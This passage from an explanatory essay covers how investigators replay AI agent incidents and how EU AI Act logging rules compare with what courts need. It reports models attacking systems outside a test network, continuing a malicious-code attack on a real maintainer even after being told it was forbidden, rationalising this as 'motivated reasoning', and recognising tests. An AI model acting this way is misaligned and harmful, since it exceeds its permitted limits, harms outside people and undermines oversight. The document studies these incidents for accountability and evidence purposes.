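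Investigators can safely use these statements to form hypotheses. If a model writes "this is real" and then attacks, that is important evidence that the information was available to it. A statement that excuses the action deserves less trust, and investigators should compare it with what the model does when the excuse no longer applies.

### Replaying an incident

That comparison is possible because investigators can rerun the model. They cut the transcript at a chosen point, change one thing, and let the model continue many times while another program simulates the outside world. A conflict investigator can rerun the software that flagged a crater, but can't rerun the attack to see what the gunner would have done with different information.

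The results for Mythos 5 in the two incidents were as follows:

| What investigators changed | What the model said | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: added signs that the internet was real, just before the decision to upload | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11% | Acted outside the test network about 45% of the time, with or without the signs |
| Anthropic: added a line plainly stating that the system was on the public internet | Not reported here | Never used the original upload route, though it looked for a simulated one in 22% |
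| AISI: added 16 clarifications to the summary, including that the maintainer was a real person | Mostly said, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm | Continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays |
| AISI: also added a section forbidding the attack | Not reported here | Continued in 3 of 25 |

When the model had more evidence that the targets were real, what it said changed much more than what it did. This is good evidence against the simple explanation that it attacked because it mistook real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favored completing tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm this.

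The plain statement in Anthropic's replays worked much better than AISI's 16 clarifications, perhaps partly because of where the text appeared. Anthropic placed the statement in the latest reply the model read, while AISI edited a summary of earlier work. In another of Anthropic's tests, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came last, but only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier.

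Replays estimate how often each outcome would occur, so they can also correct a favorable impression left by a single accurate transcript. In one transcript, an internal Anthropic research model broke into outside systems, eventually realized they were real, and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed the episode, the model continued attacking in most runs, so stopping may have been luck.

These estimates apply only to the replayed conditions. Both teams used software to invent the replies, and both started partway through a run. In AISI's replays and some of Anthropic's, the model had already begun to misbehave, so it may partly have been continuing that behavior. AISI also replaced the misleading words in the summary before making any other change, so its baseline differed from the original. AISI left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of its main replay results because the model recognized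 the simulation too often.

Rates from newly built scenarios vary even more. In AISI's 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's re-creation of the PyPI incident, the rate of severely harmful actions was about 80 percent for Mythos 5 and about 30 percent for the two newer models. The teams counted different actions in different situations, so there is reason to distrust any single misconduct rate for a model. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real, because the newer models more often noted that they might be in a test of their behavior.

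### Who investigates the investigator's own system

A company that investigates its own model chooses which transcripts to search and what to publish, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic's September assessment was harsher on Claude than the July one, which counts in the company's favor, and Anthropic published the full PyPI transcript so that others could check its reading. But outsiders still can't see what an internal search missed. Anthropic discovered the missed transcripts while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so the prospect of outside review had already improved the investigation.

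AISI doesn't sell models, but it played a part in its own incident by deliberately giving the agents internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. A report focused on the model's behavior could draw attention away from that decision, although AISI published separate accounts of its security changes. AISI and Anthropic also shared findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker corroboration than two separate investigations would provide.

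The grading software creates another link. AISI used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run its simulations and to classify all the models' responses, including Opus 5's own. If Opus 5 tends to grade a certain kind of reasoning too leniently, that could affect every result. Anthropic also used language models as graders and could not check all their output by hand. Both teams could estimate this error by having people grade a random sample without seeing the software's answers.

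Outside reviews vary a great deal in what the reviewer can see and say:

- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions.
- For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company supplied extensive internal data. It could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was missing.
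- METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research did the work. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI on a case involving roughly 700 agents.

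METR's agreement with Anthropic on the four Claude incidents initially runs for eight weeks. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Access to surrounding material matters most, because a reviewer who receives only the transcripts the company selected can check how the company interpreted them but not whether its search missed others. A defense lawyer who receives 1,000 of 15,000 videos has the same problem.

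### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. High-risk systems include those that identify people remotely from their faces, but don't clearly include gunshot sensors. An AI agent counts as high-risk only if its intended use is high-risk. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. It also excludes most testing before a product reaches the market, so it might not cover test runs like those in which the Claude incidents occurred.

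These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late, and in 2026 the Council and the European Parliament agreed on new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Two standards are meant to supply the technical detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If the Commission formally adopts a European standard for these duties, developers who follow it will be presumed to comply.

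The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as searching for a match to a face recorded by a security camera. The table compares the minimum log it requires for such systems with the processing record a court would want.

| What a court would want | What the Act's minimum log contains |
|---|---|
| Time of the search | Start and end of each use |
| Material searched | The reference database |
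| Every input | Only inputs that led to a match |
| Preprocessing, settings and threshold | Not listed |
| Model version | Not listed, though separate technical documentation must identify the system's version |
| Raw score and other candidates | Not listed |
| Each reviewer's first and final answer | The identity of the people who verified the result |

A log that keeps only successful searches would omit the failed search in *Arteaga* and wouldn't show whether an operator had lowered the threshold until somebody matched. The Act normally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this for the police. Police also may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the output of such a search. This is a stronger version of the lead rule than a warning on a printout, though a decision based on a match and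 a lineup might still comply.

Providers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. Six months can be too short when a log is needed as evidence. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams about ten months after the face search, so a log kept for only the minimum period would already have been gone. Operators should preserve the log from the time anyone relies on a finding against a person until the last appeal is over.

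Under another provision, which is closer to what a court needs, the provider of a high-risk system involved in a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. For an AI agent, this would mean keeping the exact model, its instructions and its connected software, because replaying the incident with an updated model would test a different system from the one involved.

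An operator that controls its records can also change them, or delete an embarrassing transcript from its own server. A video that thousands of people have shared is less vulnerable because nobody can delete every copy. Article 12 doesn't require anyone to deposit hashes with an outsider, but AI companies and police suppliers could do so automatically and at little cost. Courts therefore needn't make the allowances for them that they should make for people who film under fire.
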